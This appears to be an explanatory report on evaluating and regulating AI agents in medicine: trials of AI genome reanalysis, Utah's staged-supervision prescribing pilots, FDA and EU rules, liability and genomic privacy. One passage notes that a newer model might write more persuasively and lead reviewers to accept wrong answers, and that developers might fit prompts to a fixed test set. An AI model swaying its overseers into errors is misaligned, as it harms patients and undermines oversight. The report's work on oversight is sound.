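OpenAI calls for prospective studies at several hospitals to compare AI-assisted reanalysis of unsolved genomes with standard practice. The studies would measure diagnostic yield, time to a candidate, clinicians' effort, false leads, cost and effects on care. The Boston study measured only diagnostic yield.

An agent that proposes more candidates will tend to raise both the yield and the number of false leads, so the outcomes need to be read together. Reviewers' hours per confirmed diagnosis would be a useful combined measure. "Standard practice" should also include a fixed-rule program such as Talos.

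One hospital would struggle to run such a study alone. If standard reanalysis finds a diagnosis in 5% of patients and the agent finds one in 8%, a trial would need about 1,050 patients in each group, or 2,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Boston team had 376 patients. A smaller study could run both methods on every patient's stored genome and compare how many diagnoses each finds. It couldn't fairly compare the time or effort each method takes, because a reviewer who had seen one method's answer would already know it when reviewing the other's.

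The Manton Center will lead the next stage with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. Its planned genetics assistant is supposed to work with any company's models, which reduces the conflict of interest. The conflict would shrink further if outside geneticists judged the candidates without knowing which method produced them.

Topol proposes a randomized trial of AI alone, clinicians alone and both together. It could test whether doctors improve a strong system or make it worse, which a comparison of doctors with and without AI can't do. For genomes, the trial's designers would have to define "AI alone", because a person still has to take the blood sample and a laboratory has to confirm the variant. It could mean that the agent chooses which findings go to the laboratory, with no geneticist screening them first. An ethics committee might accept that more readily than letting the agent choose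 a treatment.

Topol thinks the trial would be hard to fund and run, and the models are still improving steeply.

Both proposals also need a main outcome, and *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the difficulty of choosing one. A confirmed variant is easy to attribute to the model but may change nothing for the patient, while mortality matters a great deal but depends on many other things. For rare disease, a reasonable compromise might be to measure whether the diagnosis changed the patient's treatment or monitoring within a year.

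### When the model changes before the trial ends

The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patients in July 2025, and its results were published in June 2026. By then, OpenAI had released several newer models. A hospital that waits for a trial of the current version will keep waiting as long as new models come out faster than trial results.

One answer is to test every new version on the same solved cases. Suppose the old version solves 180 of 200 cases and the new one solves 170. Whether the drop is real depends on the individual cases:

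| Cases only the old version solved | Cases only the new version solved | Net loss | Chance of a gap at least this large by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 10 | About 3% |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | About 20% |

In the first row, the new version is probably worse. In the second, the two versions disagree so often that a gap of ten could easily be due to chance. A hospital that records only the total score can't tell these situations apart.

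The hospital would have to keep the cases private and replace some of them from time to time, because developers who keep adjusting prompts against one set will eventually fit the prompts to it. Each major update should also come with a short test with a few reviewers, because the set tests only the agent. If the new version writes more persuasively, reviewers may accept more of its wrong answers even though its score hasn't changed.

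Trials can also allow for change. Platform trials, which have been used in cancer and COVID-19 research, add new treatments and drop old ones while patients continue to enroll. A platform trial of agents could replace the model once a new version passed the fixed set, while keeping the harness and the review procedure the same. The result would apply to the whole procedure more than to any one model.

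The FDA already accepts plans in which a manufacturer sets out future changes to a product on sale. Planning these changes is harder when another company supplies the model and can update it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency wants advice on contracts and technical controls for detecting such updates. The agency has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterward. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice.

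### Utah's acne pilot and the rule of three

Utah has chosen to loosen supervision in stages. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

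Suppose physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a system that handles 100 cases without an error could still have a true error rate of about 3%, or one prescription in 33. After 500 cases without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. A system with a true error rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error.

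The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician misses half of them, finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 6%.

Weekly samples are good at detecting a sudden collapse in quality but slow to detect a modest problem. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week with a 1% error rate, and a physician checks 20. The sample contains an error only 18% of the time, so the first one turns up after five or six weeks on average, by which time about 55 wrong prescriptions have gone out. This may be acceptable for acne, because most mistakes would cause irritation or a delay, and the patient can stop using the cream. Some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, however.

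Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. On April 20, 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill and that each agreement is a controlled test.

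### Why genomes and scans are harder to stage

A physician can judge an acne prescription in minutes from a photograph and a short questionnaire. Checking the first 100 genomes would take 400 hours, assuming, as before, four leads per genome and an hour per lead. Confirmation may take months, and if the agent misses a diagnosis, nobody may ever find out.

Patients with acne also resemble one another far more than patients with rare diseases do, and the rule of three applies only to cases like those already checked. If 5 of the first 100 patients have a large deletion and the agent handles all 5 correctly, its true error rate on deletions could still be as high as 45%. At the Boston yield of 4.8%, 100 unsolved genomes would also contain only about five diagnoses that the agent could find, far too few to estimate how many it misses.

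The consequences are also harder to reverse, since a false genetic diagnosis can lead to surgery or a decision about having children.

A laboratory could instead loosen supervision by type of finding. It might start with variants that several laboratories have already classified as pathogenic in a gene that matches the patient's illness, and reduce review once the AI had handled a few hundred of them correctly. It would keep full review indefinitely for proposals that involve two genes, a poor-quality region or an unusual form of a disease. For scans, it could supervise the measurement of known lumps separately from the search for new ones. It would keep confirmatory tests for both.

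### The line between decision support and a medical device in the US

Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it states how the agency intends to apply the law. Software must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of measurements.
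2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results, reports and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation independently.

An agent that opens a patient's scans or genome fails the first criterion. The guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists variant files (VCFs) as an example of a "pattern", including those already filtered for disease-related variants. Even a table prepared by an analyst, like the one in the Boston study, would therefore seem to count as a pattern.

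| What the software does | Status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Matches a diagnosis in the record to treatment guidelines, for a doctor | Outside device rules if the doctor can check the basis |
| Suggests more frequent mammograms from family history and the BRCA1 result in the record | Outside device rules on the same condition |
| Proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, for a doctor to review and finalize | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one recommendation is appropriate and the other criteria are met |
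| Measures or interprets the scan itself | Medical device |
| Interprets a variant file | Medical device |
| Advises patients directly about diagnosis or treatment | Medical device, though FDA policy exempts some low-risk uses |

A BRCA1 result in a laboratory report is medical information, while the row in the variant file that produced it is part of a pattern, even though both record the same genetic fact. This distinction is sensible because the laboratory has already checked the result in its report.

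The fourth criterion reflects the FDA's concern about automation bias. The agency doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet this criterion, because the doctor would have too little time to check the output. It also recommends that the output mention missing or corrupted data. An agent that treats an empty file as a normal result would fail to do this.

Software that counts as a medical device can be sold legally, though the manufacturer may need the FDA's permission first, depending on the risk. But according to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way, so hospitals had no authorized general-purpose agent to buy for this work.

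Whether software counts as a medical device also depends on what its developer intends it to do. Anthropic sells Claude Code for programming, and a customer's ability to use it on an MRI scan doesn't automatically make it a medical device. In its account of the Boston study, OpenAI states that it doesn't endorse using any of its products for diagnosis. Such wording probably helps keep a general-purpose model outside device rules, but it does little to protect people who use the model for diagnosis anyway.

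The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper proposes ranking the risk of generative AI software by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how serious an error would be. On that scale, an agent that drafts a list of candidate genes carries less risk than one that orders the test. The paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices. It is not draft guidance and proposes no separate framework for agents. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, some of them after the October 19 deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

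### The EU's postponed duties

In the European Union, the AI Act adds duties on top of existing medical device law. Most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk under the Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy. Developers must also enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias.

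An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. The new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act is December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The date for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, including medical devices, is August 2, 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

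| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

An agent sold to interpret genomes or scans would normally fall in the second row. EU device law already requires evidence of its safety and performance, but because of the delay, the Act's specific requirements for logs and human oversight won't apply to such products for another 20 months.

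### Who is liable for a mistake

In the US, a patient who sues over harm from a wrong diagnosis usually sues the doctor or hospital under state malpractice law, where the test is whether the care was reasonable. A doctor who uses an AI agent can look careless afterward for following its wrong advice or for overruling its right advice.

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strong for faults inside the model, which no doctor can inspect, but weaker when a hospital connects the wrong files or gives its reviewers two minutes per report. The FDA can require more testing from manufacturers,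 but it doesn't decide malpractice cases.

Utah dealt with part of the problem by contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The agreement relaxes specified rules for the company but leaves injured users free to seek other legal remedies, and it includes an explicit statement that the state isn't endorsing the technology. A hospital could ask for the same liability clause when it buys an agent.

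Responsibility is harder to divide when an analysis combines several systems, because each party could blame another. In the invented case of the woman with lung cysts, one company's AI scribe recorded her stepbrother's collapsed lung as hers, a second company's agent relied on the note, and a doctor ordered years of kidney scans.

### Genomic privacy

A genome is hard to make anonymous because so little of it is enough to identify someone. Take 30 unlinked positions where two letters are equally common. Two unrelated people have the same result at any one position 37.5% of the time, so the chance that they match at all 30 is:

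0.375³⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹³

A patient's genetic data is very unlikely to match that of any of the world's roughly eight billion other people by chance. Anyone who has another DNA sample from the patient can therefore match it to an unnamed file. Even the few dozen rows that an agent sends to a company's model may be enough for a match, especially if they contain rare variants.

The file also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it. A parent and child share half their DNA, as do full siblings on average. If a leak reveals that a woman inherited a damaging BRCA1 variant, each of her full siblings has about a 50% chance of carrying it. A person can also be identified through a cousin's entry in a genealogy database, even without a sample from that person. In the 2023 breach at the DNA-testing company 23andMe, hackers got into about 14,000 accounts and used a feature for finding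 relatives to reach data on nearly seven million people.

Patients cannot change their genomes after a leak, and the leaked data may reveal more about them as researchers learn the effects of more genetic variants.

US federal health privacy law applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not to a company to which patients upload their own files. Another federal law bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, but it doesn't cover life or disability insurance. EU law allows companies to process genetic data only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent.

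Utah's agreement prohibits Nolla from selling or leasing patients' data and requires it to remove identifying details from individual records before outside auditors use them to check results. Removing those details could work well for an acne questionnaire, but auditors checking genome results would need to work inside the hospital's own systems, because removing the name from a genome would not be enough to protect the patient's identity.

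Jim Weinstein of Microsoft told the National Academies workshop that the company believes patients own their data. Ownership is an awkward idea for information that a family shares, but it supports letting patients decide whether an outside company sees their files. The Boston team kept its de-identified data within approved environments. A hospital can go further by running an open model on its own computers, as the German myeloma study did, though that model may be weaker. It can also use fixed programs to process the variant file locally and send an outside model only gene names and symptoms. That protects more of the genome, but the outside model then can't check whether a variant is real.
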